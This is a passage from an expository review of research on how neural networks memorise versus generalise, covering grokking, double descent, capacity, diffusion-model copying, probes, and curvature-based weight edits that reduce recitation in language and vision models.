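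A likely reason for this order is that a shared pattern lowers the loss on thousands of images at once, so almost every training step moves the weights towards it, while a wrong label on one photograph affects the weights only when that photograph is used in a step. Consistent with this, Arpit and colleagues found that when they enlarged the training set, the number of epochs needed to fit it rose much more for noisy data than for real data, because new real images mostly repeat patterns the network has already learned.

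The networks also became more complicated as they began fitting the noise. The researchers measured the share of unseen images that a network would label differently if each pixel changed by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice. This share rose sharply while the network was fitting random labels, which suggests that it was drawing many small boundaries around individual examples.

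### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported the opposite order, known as grokking. They trained small transformers on tasks such as modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. The networks first answered every training problem correctly but almost no others, and began to answer the others correctly much later. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer that fitted its training problems within a few hundred steps but did not generalise until about step 100,000. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, it never generalised.

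Song and Ye summarise a 2023 explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which two circuits (sets of weights that together do one job) compete inside the network. One stores the training answers and forms quickly. The other carries out the general rule and forms slowly, but it gets the same answers with smaller weights.

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose this sum must be 300 to store the training answers but only 100 to encode a rule that produces them. The network stores answers first, because each stored answer lowers the loss immediately while a partly learned rule lowers it very little. Once the network gets all the training answers right, the prediction loss is close to zero and the penalty makes up most of the total loss. Training can then reduce the total by strengthening the rule and shrinking the weights that store the answers. With a larger training set,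 this switch should reduce the penalty more, because storing more answers takes more weight while the rule needs no more than before.

The network changes gradually before its test accuracy suddenly jumps. Song and Ye cite work by Nanda and colleagues, who traced the wave-like patterns used for modular addition and found them forming before test accuracy improved. They also cite evidence that weight decay doesn't fully explain grokking. Thilak and colleagues saw it without any explicit penalty on the weights, often with recurring cycles late in training caused by the optimiser. Pearce and colleagues showed that a network can generalise at once if its inputs already place the numbers around a circle, which suits arithmetic with remainders. The delay therefore depends partly on how hard it is for the network to find a good representation of the numbers.

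### Complexity during grokking

If a rule replaces a list of stored answers, the network should become simpler as it groks. DeMoss and colleagues tested this by compressing the weights at many points during training.

Compressing the raw weights reveals almost nothing, because they are full of random digits left over from the starting values and the random order of the training data. The researchers therefore rounded the weights and replaced the weight matrices with simpler approximations. They looked for the coarsest version that changed the training loss by less than a small tolerance, then compressed it with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. The file size is an upper limit on the network's Kolmogorov complexity. Without rounding, the files were more than ten times larger and their size hardly changed during training.

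With rounding, the file grew as the network fitted its training problems and shrank as accuracy on unseen problems rose. Networks without weight decay never generalised, and their files grew and stayed large. The shrinking file suggests that a short rule had replaced a table of answers, a change that shortens a two-part code.

However, weight decay may make weights easier to round and compress whether or not the network has found a rule. The two kinds of network differed both in weight decay and in whether they generalised, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Training a network on random labels with the same weight decay would help separate them, since random labels contain no rule to learn.

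A network can also generalise without becoming very simple. The addition model that Du and colleagues trained with 5% wrong answers both learned to add and memorised the wrong answers. Its weights must store these exceptions as well as the rule, so it could never become as simple as a network that stores only the rule.

### Full models and double descent

Morris and colleagues link generalisation to capacity. In their account, a language model with no room left to store passages separately has to share information between them, and this shared information helps it predict new text.

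Their evidence is a pattern called double descent, in which a model's error on new data is highest around the point where the model can only just fit its training data, and lower on either side. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line, each with a small error. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten points, but only by swinging widely between them, so it predicts new points badly. With a hundred measurements, the same curve can't pass through every point, and the best fit stays close to the line. When a model instead has far more adjustable numbers than it needs to fit the data, training tends to find a smooth fit, and the error falls again.

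When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, the loss on unseen text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the training set exceeded it. The turning point came at roughly 100,000 passages of 64 tokens, depending on the size of the model. This is about the right scale, since 100,000 passages would fill a 7-million-parameter model if each contained 250 bits that the model couldn't predict from general patterns.

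Earlier researchers had plotted double descent against the number of parameters or examples. Measuring both the data and the model in bits makes it possible to predict more precisely where the turning point should be. But Morris and colleagues present the idea that a full model is forced to share information between examples as one theory. A larger training set also gives a model more evidence about English, which would improve its predictions even if it had spare capacity.

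Double descent also occurs on random strings, where it can't be a sign of generalisation. A model that has stored its training strings makes confident wrong guesses about new ones, so encoding a new string with the model takes more than the 704 bits the string contains. Once there are too many training strings to store, the model becomes less confident and the excess shrinks. Some of the improvement on web text could have the same cause.

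The earlier noise experiments also fit poorly with the idea that limited capacity helps a network generalise. On noisy versions of MNIST, Arpit and colleagues got the best accuracy on unseen digits from larger networks, although smaller ones were enough for clean data. They suggest that spare capacity lets a network store the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned about the rest. They saw no such relation for random labels on CIFAR-10.

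### Generalising with room to spare

If models generalise because they run out of room to store training examples, a model with plenty of room should store them before it generalises. Song and Ye tested this with small two-layer transformers of different widths on their modular division task, using different primes p. They trained the models on half of the problems, used the other half as a test set, and repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

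The smallest models could not learn the task, and the largest grokked. Models of intermediate size did well on unseen problems as soon as they did well on the training problems. Some of these had an estimated capacity well above what they needed to store every training answer, so a model can generalise without first filling its capacity.

Song and Ye propose that the order depends on a race between two processes, and they measured the speed of each:

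- The generalisation time is the number of epochs before a model trained on division gets 99% of unseen problems right.
- The memorisation time is the number of epochs before the same kind of model gets 99% of its training labels right when those labels are random. The random dataset is as large as the division dataset and its labels contain the same number of bits.

Memorisation time depended almost entirely on how much of the model's capacity the labels would fill. For n labels from a vocabulary of V tokens and a model with P parameters, this fraction is

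f = n log₂ V / (0.785 P),

where 0.785 is the capacity in bits per parameter that they had measured for these models. When they plotted memorisation time against f, the results for different primes and model sizes fell roughly on one curve:

T = 12.068 exp(11.109 f).

They fitted this curve to values of f between 0.018 and 0.513, so it says nothing reliable about models that are nearly full.

For p = 113, the training labels hold about 43,300 bits. A model with 500,000 parameters has a capacity of about 392,000 bits, so f is about 0.11 and memorisation takes about 41 epochs. A model with 110,000 parameters has a capacity of about 86,000 bits, so f is about 0.50 and memorisation takes about 3,200 epochs. The smaller model takes nearly 80 times as long as the larger one to memorise the labels, even though its capacity is about twice what they require.

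Generalisation time also fell as models grew, but less steeply. The fitted formula is

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11).

To find where the two times are equal, Song and Ye refitted memorisation time on a selected range of f and got 2.94 exp(15.5 f). The table compares the formulas for p = 113.

| Parameters | Memorisation time, full-range fit | Memorisation time, refitted | Generalisation time |
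|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 3,200 epochs | 7,000 epochs | 240 epochs |
| 500,000 | 41 epochs | 16 epochs | 45 epochs |

The two memorisation formulas differ by a factor of more than two, so none of these figures is precise. Under both formulas, however, the smaller model should learn to divide long before it could have stored the answers, and the larger one should store the answers first.

Differences in learning speed can also explain why networks learn general patterns first on photographs but memorise first on arithmetic. Patterns in photographs are quicker to learn than random labels, so the network learns them first. The rule for modular division is slow to learn because knowing part of it hardly helps, while a large model can memorise a few thousand answers quickly.

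### A limit on grokking

With the refitted formula, the memorisation and generalisation times for p = 113 are equal at about 240,000 parameters and again at about 5 million. Models between those sizes should memorise first, while smaller or larger ones should generalise first. The second crossing occurs because generalisation time keeps falling as models grow, but memorisation time can't fall below 2.94 epochs.

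A larger prime means more problems and labels to store, so memorisation takes longer at every model size. As the prime grows, the two crossing points move closer together and meet at a prime of about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Above that value, the formulas predict that no model will grok consistently, meaning in all ten training runs.

Song and Ye had fitted the formulas on primes from 97 to 139, so larger primes tested whether the formulas held outside that range. The range of model sizes that grokked consistently did shrink. They still found five cases of consistent grokking at primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Some grokking remained even at 199, where 30 of the 190 runs showed a delay. Whether a model size counts as grokking consistently also depends on the number of runs. Counting five seeds per model size instead of ten changed the classification of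 76 of the 1,736 combinations of prime and size.

### What the race leaves open

Across the ten smaller primes, the crossing point predicted almost perfectly which primes would need larger models to grok, with a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking typically began at about two thirds of the predicted number of parameters.

A high correlation is easier to get when both quantities grow with the prime. The crossing point also gave better predictions than the prime alone or capacity alone, which is better evidence for the race. But the generalisation time and the grokking delay come from the same training runs, so the crossing point is not an independent forecast. A network may also store answers while it learns to divide, and the measured generalisation time includes any help or interference from that.

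Changing the training settings gave weaker support. Song and Ye tested 42 combinations of weight decay and prime, but could locate both the crossing point and the start of grokking in only 19. In those cases, the crossing point added no detectable information beyond the prime and the weight decay. Changing either weight decay or the learning rate can alter both speeds, so these experiments don't show that slowing memorisation alone would delay grokking.

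The training problems were scored with dropout on, which makes a network perform worse, and the unseen problems with dropout off. Scoring random training labels with dropout off made memorisation appear 2 to 14 times faster. Some models that seemed to generalise at once may therefore have answered the training problems correctly a little earlier than the scores suggest.

Much of the grokking in these experiments was also mild. Any positive delay counted as grokking, and for p = 113, the shortest delays for models with about 138,000 to 155,000 parameters were only two or three epochs. At 13 training steps per epoch, that is around 26 to 39 steps, compared with roughly 100,000 in the example from DeMoss and colleagues. The race may explain which process finishes first, but not why the slower one sometimes takes so much longer.

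### Image generators

Diffusion models have the same two stages, but memorisation harms them more than it harms classifiers. A classifier can store wrong labels and still classify new photographs well. A diffusion model that reached the lowest possible training loss would turn noise only into exact copies of its training pictures.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) studied when diffusion models start to copy their training pictures. They trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces from the CelebA collection. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

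For a model with 4 million parameters, picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies of training pictures first appeared after about 300 steps for each picture in the set. With 1,024 pictures, that is about 300,000 steps, so the model produces good new faces for some 200,000 steps before copying starts. With 32,768 pictures, copying should start at around 10 million steps. With fewer than about 330, it should start before the quality has levelled off.

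Widening the network sped up both stages by the same proportion, so model size had little effect on which stage came first in the tested range of 1 million to 16 million parameters. In modular division, however, a larger model can reverse the order.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, repeated the test with 2,048 to 16,384 colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and models of up to 201 million parameters. Memorisation again started later in proportion to the size of the training set, and it started sooner in larger models. More data and more parameters both improved the best pictures a model produced before it began to memorise. Marion and Wu argue that the ratio of capacity to data can't explain this, because adding parameters raises the ratio while adding data lowers it.

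They also saw an unexpected kind of double descent during training, in which the generated pictures came to resemble real ones more closely, then less closely, then more closely again. This happened whether they compared the generated pictures with training pictures or with unseen ones, so overfitting can't be the cause. They found no explanation, and similar experiments on ImageNet did not show the double descent.

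Researchers disagree about whether repetition affects when memorisation starts. With a larger training set, a model sees each picture less often in a given number of steps, which could explain why copying starts later. Bonnaire and colleagues ruled this out for their models by using the whole training set at every step, so that each picture came up equally often whatever the size of the set. Larger sets still delayed copying. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also reports that memorisation starts after a time proportional to the number of pictures, regardless of the batch size (the number of pictures used per step). But Marion and Wu found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before memorisation, so it began after about the same number of passes through the training set. They used a different training algorithm from Bonnaire and colleagues and batches of at most 128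 pictures, and either difference may contribute to the different result.

### Why copying comes later

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, traced the delay to the way a diffusion model sees each picture many times with different noise added. They examined a matrix that records how strongly training on one noisy picture changes the network's output on another. Its eigenvalues set the speed at which the network learns different patterns. For n pictures with d pixels each and m noisy versions of every picture, a pattern with eigenvalue λ takes a time proportional to

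nm / (dλ).

For features that many faces share, λ grows in proportion to nm/d, so the learning time does not depend on the number of pictures. For details that tie the noisy versions to one picture, λ grows only with m, so the learning time is proportional to n/d and doubles when the number of pictures doubles.

The mathematics assumes a very wide network with weights that barely move during training, but the researchers also tested the idea on an ordinary network. They trained it on 256 faces with a penalty chosen to suppress the patterns with small eigenvalues. The network produced no copies in 10,000 steps, while about half the pictures from a network without the penalty were copies. Its loss on unseen faces was no worse. This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation between two measured times, because the researchers changed the part of learning they held responsible and the copying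 stopped.

The second group of eigenvalues appears only when a model is trained on several noisy versions of the same picture, so this explanation does not apply directly to classifiers or language models.

At 300 steps per picture, a commercial image generator trained on hundreds of millions of pictures would start copying them only long after any realistic training run had ended. Marion and Wu consider this enough to explain why such models rarely memorise. Yet Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which well-known generators, including Stable Diffusion, reproduced some of their training pictures. The forecast applies to a typical picture, but one that appears many times in the training data could be stored much earlier.

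### Capacity or speed?

The capacity account and the race account are partly about different things. Morris and colleagues compared models at the end of long training runs on different amounts of data, while Song and Ye looked at whether generalisation or memorisation came first within a run. A model could fit both accounts by learning general patterns early and then filling its remaining capacity with individual examples.

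The tasks also differ in how much data they require. A network can work out the rule for division modulo 113 from half of all the problems, but it can't work out English from a few thousand passages of web text. A model trained on so little text soon runs out of patterns it can learn, and can then lower its loss mainly by storing passages. Adding text uses more of the model's capacity and also makes more patterns learnable, so experiments that vary only the amount of text can't easily separate the two effects.

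The accounts conflict if the capacity account means that models generalise only once they are full. The mid-sized division models generalised with capacity unused, and the image classifiers also had unused capacity when they learned simple patterns before noise. A full model does not always generalise either, as the random strings show. These results are still consistent with a weaker version of the capacity account, in which the amount of data determines how much detail a model can keep about each example when it trains for long enough to use all its capacity.

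Bonnaire and colleagues found that both the network's capacity and its training time can limit memorisation in diffusion models. Above a certain number of training pictures, which depends on the model, the network can't represent all of them and won't memorise them however long it trains. Below that number, it has enough capacity to memorise them, and only stopping training in time prevents copying. In the simplified network they analysed mathematically, the boundary lies where the number of pictures equals the number of parameters. For real networks, they could only estimate the boundary by checking how it moved as they trained for longer.

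## Are the two kinds of information held in different parts of a network?

The addition model trained by Du and colleagues learned to add and also memorised about 2,000 wrong answers. If the rule sat in some of its weights and the wrong answers in others, an engineer could delete the answers and keep the rule. Researchers have partly managed something like this. Layers and neurons usually hold a mixture of both kinds of information, and the best general-purpose method so far separates them using combinations of many weights.

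### A model of rules and facts

In theory, a learner can keep a rule and a set of exceptions in separate components. Farné and colleagues showed this with their Rules-and-Facts model, in which they can calculate a learner's errors when the inputs and the training set are very large. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. A fraction 1 − ε of the training labels follow a rule,

y = sign(w · x / √d),

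which multiplies each number in x by a hidden weight, adds up the products and returns +1 or −1 depending on the sign. The other training labels, the "facts", are coin tosses. Nothing tells the learner which labels are facts. After training, two errors matter:

- The memorisation error is the share of facts for which the model returns the wrong label.
- The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which the model disagrees with the rule.

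A model that had learned the rule perfectly and nothing else would have a generalisation error of zero and a memorisation error of 50%, because the rule matches a label chosen by coin toss half the time. A linear model, with one adjustable weight per input number, can only express rules of this kind. Adjusting its regularisation (a penalty on large weights) lowers one error but raises the other, and no setting makes both low.

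Spare capacity changes this. Farné and colleagues studied kernel regression, which labels an input by its similarity to each training example. It behaves like an extremely wide network in which training adjusts only the last layer. Let ρ be the correlation between two inputs, which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For their purposes, any of the usual similarity functions can be replaced by

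K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ².

The linear term, with strength μ₁, can represent the rule, and the squared term, with strength μ⋆, can hold the facts. Suppose d is 10,000, so that the correlation ρ between two unrelated inputs is typically about 0.01. Then ρ² is about 0.0001 for unrelated inputs but 1 for an input compared with itself. The model can therefore use the squared term to correct its answer on one training example while hardly changing its answers on other inputs. Networks of limited width had to be wide enough to recall every fact, and widening them made it easier to keep both errors low.

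With almost no regularisation, any kernel that has a squared term recalls all the facts. How well it learns the rule at the same time depends on the balance between the two terms. For a squared-error loss, the best balance is

μ₁²/μ⋆² = 1 / (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

If 10% of the labels are facts, this ratio is about 1.06, so the terms should be nearly equal. If half are facts, it is about 0.19, and the squared term should be more than five times as large. At the best balance, the model recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can. A kernel with a larger linear term can match it on the rule, but only with regularisation that stops it recalling some facts. One with a larger squared term recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. With the hinge loss, another common choice, a model tuned to learn the rule as well as possible always fails to recall some facts.

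When data are scarce, a model that both memorises and generalises can get nearly as few new inputs wrong as the best possible method. With 10% of the training examples being facts and about 2.2 examples for each number in the input, the best of these models gets 20.8% of new inputs wrong, while the lowest error any method could achieve is 20.1%. The gap widens with more data. A hundredfold increase in data cuts the lowest possible error to about a hundredth, but it cuts the error of squared-loss kernel regression only to about a tenth, whatever the regularisation.

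### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Farné and colleagues then built a similar task from CIFAR-10 photographs. Cats were labelled +1, dogs −1, and automobiles, which made up a fifth of the training set, were labelled at random. The trade-off remained with fixed kernels, and the models that performed best on new cats and dogs failed to memorise some of the automobile labels.

Networks that learned their own features did better. The researchers trained networks on 6,144 of these images, including 1,228 automobiles. They then froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. When the frozen features were random, the last layer that did best on new images failed to reproduce a substantial share of the automobile labels. Features from a trained two-layer network improved both performance on new images and recall of the automobile labels.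 With features from a four-layer network, the last layer that did best on new images still reproduced all 1,228 random labels.

The learned features therefore kept both kinds of information available to a simple last layer, though the experiment doesn't show that depth was the reason. The task was also easier than the mathematical version in one respect. Automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network can tell the facts from the rule by appearance alone.

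### Correct information behind wrong answers

A network can also contain more correct information than its answers show. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained several kinds of image classifier after randomising 20% to 80% of the labels. As in earlier experiments, accuracy on new images peaked early and then fell as the networks fitted the wrong labels. The researchers asked whether the hidden layers had also lost the correct information.

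They used probes, which are simple classifiers that work from the numbers a hidden layer computes. For each class, one of these probes finds the main direction of those numbers among the training images with that label, and it assigns a new image to the class with the closest direction. The probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network, but it can still work because the errors are spread evenly across the other classes. With ten digits and 80% of labels randomised, about 28% of the images labelled "3" are 3s, while each of the other digits makes up about 8%.

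In most of the networks, a probe on at least one layer classified new images better than the network itself did. Ketha and Ramaswamy call this latent generalisation. The probe's accuracy mostly rose with the network's early in training, then fell less steeply.

They also moved the hidden information into the output by replacing the weights of the network's last layer with the probe's class directions and setting the layer's other constants to zero. Many networks then classified new images better without any further training. Where the researchers plotted training accuracy, which was measured against the corrupted labels, it generally fell to about the share of those labels that were correct, so the edited networks no longer returned most of the wrong ones. When training on the corrupted labels resumed, much of the improvement often faded.

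ResNet-18, the most modern design they tested, was an exception. Its best probe results came from early layers, so replacing the last layer helped less and sometimes made the network worse. A more general problem is that the probes scored well above chance even on untrained networks with random weights, and in a few cases with heavily corrupted labels they did better there than on the trained network. Random layers preserve much of the structure of an image, so some of what a probe finds was never learned. The results also depend on the choice of probe. When corruption was high, a standard linear probe, trained to fit the corrupted labels, usually found less correct information than the class directions did.

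### Sorting neurons

Liu and Lu also tried to separate the two kinds of information by neuron. Their frequency filter had recovered the rule from the noisy addition network, but it requires knowing the form of the rule in advance, and they wanted a method that doesn't. They ranked neurons by the largest contribution each could make to the output. They then took the group from the top of the ranking that did best on a separate set of correct sums, and the smallest group from the bottom that could still reproduce the noisy labels.

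In wide networks, the two groups had no neurons in common, but the neurons outside the rule group must still have held part of the rule. Keeping only the rule group improved accuracy on new sums far less than filtering the whole network did, and filtering the rule group alone was also less effective.

A rule and an exception can share the same weights and still be separable along directions, meaning fixed combinations of changes to several weights. Suppose a network has two weights, 5 and 3, and stores a rule in their average and an exception in their difference. The pair (5, 3) is then (4, 4) for the rule plus (1, −1) for the exception. Setting the second weight to zero leaves (5, 0), which is (2.5, 2.5) plus (2.5, −2.5), so the rule is weaker and the exception stronger. Subtracting (1, −1) from the original pair instead leaves (4, 4), which is the rule alone.

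### Loss curvature

For most tasks, nobody knows the useful directions in advance. One way to look for them is to measure loss curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Earlier researchers had found that memorised examples have sharply curved losses. A small change to the weights a model uses to recognise one exact example can sharply raise the loss on that example.

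Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, argue that this reverses when curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 examples, each with its own direction. Along each of these directions, the loss has a curvature of 100 for the direction's own example and 0 for the other 999, so the average is 0.1. A direction that all the examples use might have a curvature of only 1 for each example, but its average is also 1, ten times that of a direction used by a single example.

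The usual way to estimate this average is the Fisher information, a matrix F that measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. If the weights move by a small amount δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, averaged over the data, is approximately

½ δᵀFδ,

in natural-log units. The calculation uses labels drawn from the model's own predictions, so it doesn't require the correct ones.

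### The weight edit

The Fisher information for a million weights has a trillion entries, which is too many to handle directly. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which replaces this matrix with two much smaller ones. They applied it to the MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, in five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. At each weight matrix W, record the inputs a and the gradients g, which show how the loss responds to changes in the outputs. Average the products aaᵀ into a matrix A and the products ggᵀ into a matrix G.
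2. Find the eigenvectors of A and G. Each eigenvector vⱼ of A is a pattern in the inputs, and its eigenvalue tⱼ measures how strong that pattern is. Each eigenvector uᵢ of G is a pattern in the outputs, and its eigenvalue sᵢ measures how much the loss responds to it.
3. Rewrite W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. Estimate the curvature of each component as sᵢtⱼ.
5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

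If a matrix had four components with curvatures of 6, 2, 1 and 1, a target of 60% would keep only the first. The researchers used that target for two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

Before editing anything, they compared how strongly memorised passages and other text activated these directions. At layer 22, memorised passages activated the flattest half 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised passages did. Both kinds of text therefore activated both ends of the range, but to different degrees.

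They tested the edit on passages the model could recite exactly, giving the model 64 tokens and checking the next 48. They also tested it on historical quotations, checking the last eight tokens of each. They had not used these quotations to choose any settings. The table compares the edit with two other methods. Balanced Subnet switches off individual weights, chosen to disrupt a given list of memorised passages. Singular value decomposition (SVD) also splits a matrix into components, but ranks them by their size in the matrix, without using any data.

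| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Balanced Subnet suppressed the kind of passages it was trained on, but the model could still recite most of the quotations, so the weights that matter for one set of memorised passages apparently don't matter for all of them. Balanced Subnet also made the model produce nonsense after the openings of many memorised passages. The curvature edit was much better at suppressing the quotations, which is the strongest evidence that memorised passages in general depend on flat directions.

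The edit raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits, so the loss rose from about 4.25 to 4.51 bits per token, or 17 extra bits for 64 tokens. The edit also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts more than logical reasoning.

SVD did almost as well as the curvature edit on text, so these results don't show that curvature is essential. SVD did less well in a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, which still reproduced 39.6% of the quotations after SVD and 27.7% after the curvature edit. The curvature edit also needed some supervision. Calculating the directions requires no list of memorised passages, but Merullo and colleagues needed one to choose which layers to edit.

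Some very famous text survived the edit. In a handful of sample prompts, the edited 7B model still continued the opening of the United States Constitution correctly, but it no longer produced the line that follows "Double, double toil and trouble" in *Macbeth*. A few prompts can't establish why, but a text that appears in enough documents may behave like a shared regularity, just as a phone number repeated on 1,000 pages belongs in the model part of a two-part code.

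### Wrong labels in a vision transformer

The advantage of curvature was clearer for images. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image classifier with 86 million parameters, on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised. They then edited the MLPs in its first and last blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature.

| Vision transformer | Memorised wrong labels returned | True labels given for those images | Accuracy on validation images |
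|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

After the edit, the network gave the true label for most of the images it had been trained to get wrong. It can't have learned the true labels from these images, so it must have been applying general patterns that the memorised labels had overridden. The paper gives the unedited validation accuracy as 67.0% in one place and 68.7% in another, so the edit improved accuracy by between 3 and 5 percentage points. A network trained on clean labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

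Training also affects how well the two kinds of information separate. When the researchers trained similar networks with stronger weight decay, memorised and ordinary images usually differed more in the directions they activated.

### Layer by layer

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea one layer at a time in small image classifiers, calculating each layer's Fisher information exactly instead of approximating it with K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to the CIFAR-10 training set, and the trained network memorised all 500. The researchers then kept only the sharpest directions in one layer and left the other layers unchanged.

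Restoring about 45 directions in the first layer was enough for nearly full accuracy on photographs, including new ones, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers restored more directions.

Wrong labels on real photographs were harder to isolate. With 10% of labels corrupted, the sharpest directions in the third-to-last layer favoured the correct labels when the researchers calculated the Fisher information from correctly labelled images only. The separation was weaker when they used a sample of the whole training set, and it failed when they used such a sample to edit all layers together. Needing correctly labelled images limits the method's practical value, because someone who already knows which labels are correct has less need of it. The problem may not affect every network, since Merullo and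 colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet training images for their vision transformer and mention no such filtering.

Bernstein and colleagues also measured which images contributed to which directions in the first layer. Photographs dominated the sharpest directions, and noise images dominated the flattest. But mislabelled photographs contributed in the same proportion as correctly labelled ones across the whole range. The first layer probably treats them much like correctly labelled photographs because a wrong label doesn't change how an image looks.

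Another experiment involved in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A small transformer received pairs of inputs and outputs connected by a hidden formula, and had to predict the next output. Early in training it learned to handle new formulas. Later it memorised the limited set of formulas in its training data and became worse at new ones. Keeping only the sharpest directions in the MLP of the second of its three blocks recovered about half of the lost performance on new formulas, but reduced performance on the memorised ones. The same edit to any other part of the model reduced performance on both.

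Here memorisation seemed to be concentrated in one component, but the component differs between networks. Ketha and Ramaswamy cite 2021 work by Stephenson and colleagues suggesting that memorisation happens in later layers. Merullo and colleagues found that the best places to edit were the first and last blocks of a vision transformer and three adjacent layers towards the end of a language model. They also agree with earlier researchers that memorised text is hard to pinpoint and probably spread widely. Success at editing one layer is weak evidence about where the information is stored, because recitation can stop either when the edit removes a passage or when it disrupts a layer that the stored information has to pass through.

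### What else the flat directions hold

A direction can be flat because few examples use it, even if what it holds is a genuine regularity. Bernstein and colleagues worked this out in a simple linear model. Each example has r informative features and a "barcode" of d random numbers that have nothing to do with its true label. Some training labels are wrong, and the fitted model uses the barcodes to reproduce the errors. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

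σ²d / (n − r − d − 1),

where n is the number of training examples and σ² is the variance of the label noise. With 10 informative features, 100 barcode features and 1,111 examples, the improvement is a tenth of σ². With only 211 examples it is the whole of σ², because the model can lean on the barcodes much more heavily.

The barcode features in a real network aren't labelled, so an edit has to guess which they are from their flatness. In the linear model, barcode features have a variance of 1, and with 1,111 examples an informative feature needs a variance above about 1.3 to be distinguishable from them. The edit also removes part of any informative feature with less variance than this. If few labels are wrong, this loss outweighs the gain, and it is better to remove nothing. An edit to a language model could remove a rare grammatical construction in the same way, which may explain some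 of the rise in perplexity. Merullo and colleagues also acknowledge that an uncommon direction could hold precise and sophisticated structure instead of memorised data.

Memorised examples can also share directions. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine sharpest directions for a single noise image, accuracy on all the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new photographs fell by less than one percentage point. The noise images evidently shared some of these directions. When they did the same for one mislabelled photograph, the network kept 99.8% of the wrong labels. Curvature can therefore help to weaken memorisation of many examples at once, but it isn't a reliable way to delete one chosen example.

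A model that has stopped reciting a passage may still store information about it. Suppose a model needs 5 bits to encode a passage before an edit and 15 bits afterwards, while a model that never trained on the passage would need 150. The edited model might no longer recite the passage, but it would still hold 135 bits about it. Merullo and colleagues measured recitation, not codelength, and they don't claim to have removed memories completely. When they varied the position of the prompts, the average length of text that the edited model reproduced verbatim rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

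## Are known facts, arithmetic and reasoning memorised or learned?

Recalling a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" combines memorisation and generalisation. No rule leads from "France" to "Paris", so a model has to store the pair, but it can use the pair in wordings it never saw, such as a new quiz question. Merullo and colleagues therefore place facts between reciting a passage and reasoning from scratch. Arithmetic and logic are also hard to classify, because a model can apply them to new problems but may have stored the rules, or even some of the answers.

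### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Even word-for-word copying can come about in several ways. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied passages that the open Pythia models could complete exactly, producing 32 tokens after a prompt of 32. They sorted these passages into three categories:

- Recitation covers text with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses.
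- Reconstruction covers text that repeats itself or counts upwards, which a model can complete by continuing the pattern.
- Recollection covers everything else.

Recitation was the largest category at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of the copied passages in a model with 70 million parameters to 11.34% in one with 12 billion. Reconstruction hardly grew, probably because even the smallest model could continue simple patterns.

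Prashanth and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each category to find out what makes copying likely. Extra copies of a rare passage made copying more likely, but they made little difference once a passage had more than five. Rare tokens made recollection less likely. In every category, the language models were more likely to copy a continuation that was predictable to them. An unusual prompt also made copying more likely, except in reconstruction, perhaps because only one continuation had ever followed it. The evidence on prompts is unclear for recitation, since the paper's introduction links recitation to predictable prompts.

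Recollection may not be a distinct process. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small networks to recognise the three categories, and passages the model could not copy, using only the model's attention weights, which set how much it draws on each earlier token. The F1 score for the hardest category was 64.7%, and the networks often confused recollected passages with the others. They did better with a simpler division of copied passages into those a model can largely guess from the prompt and those it has to recall. The lowest F1 score was then 89.0%. Having fewer categories makes the task easier, but the simpler division still did better after an adjustment for this.

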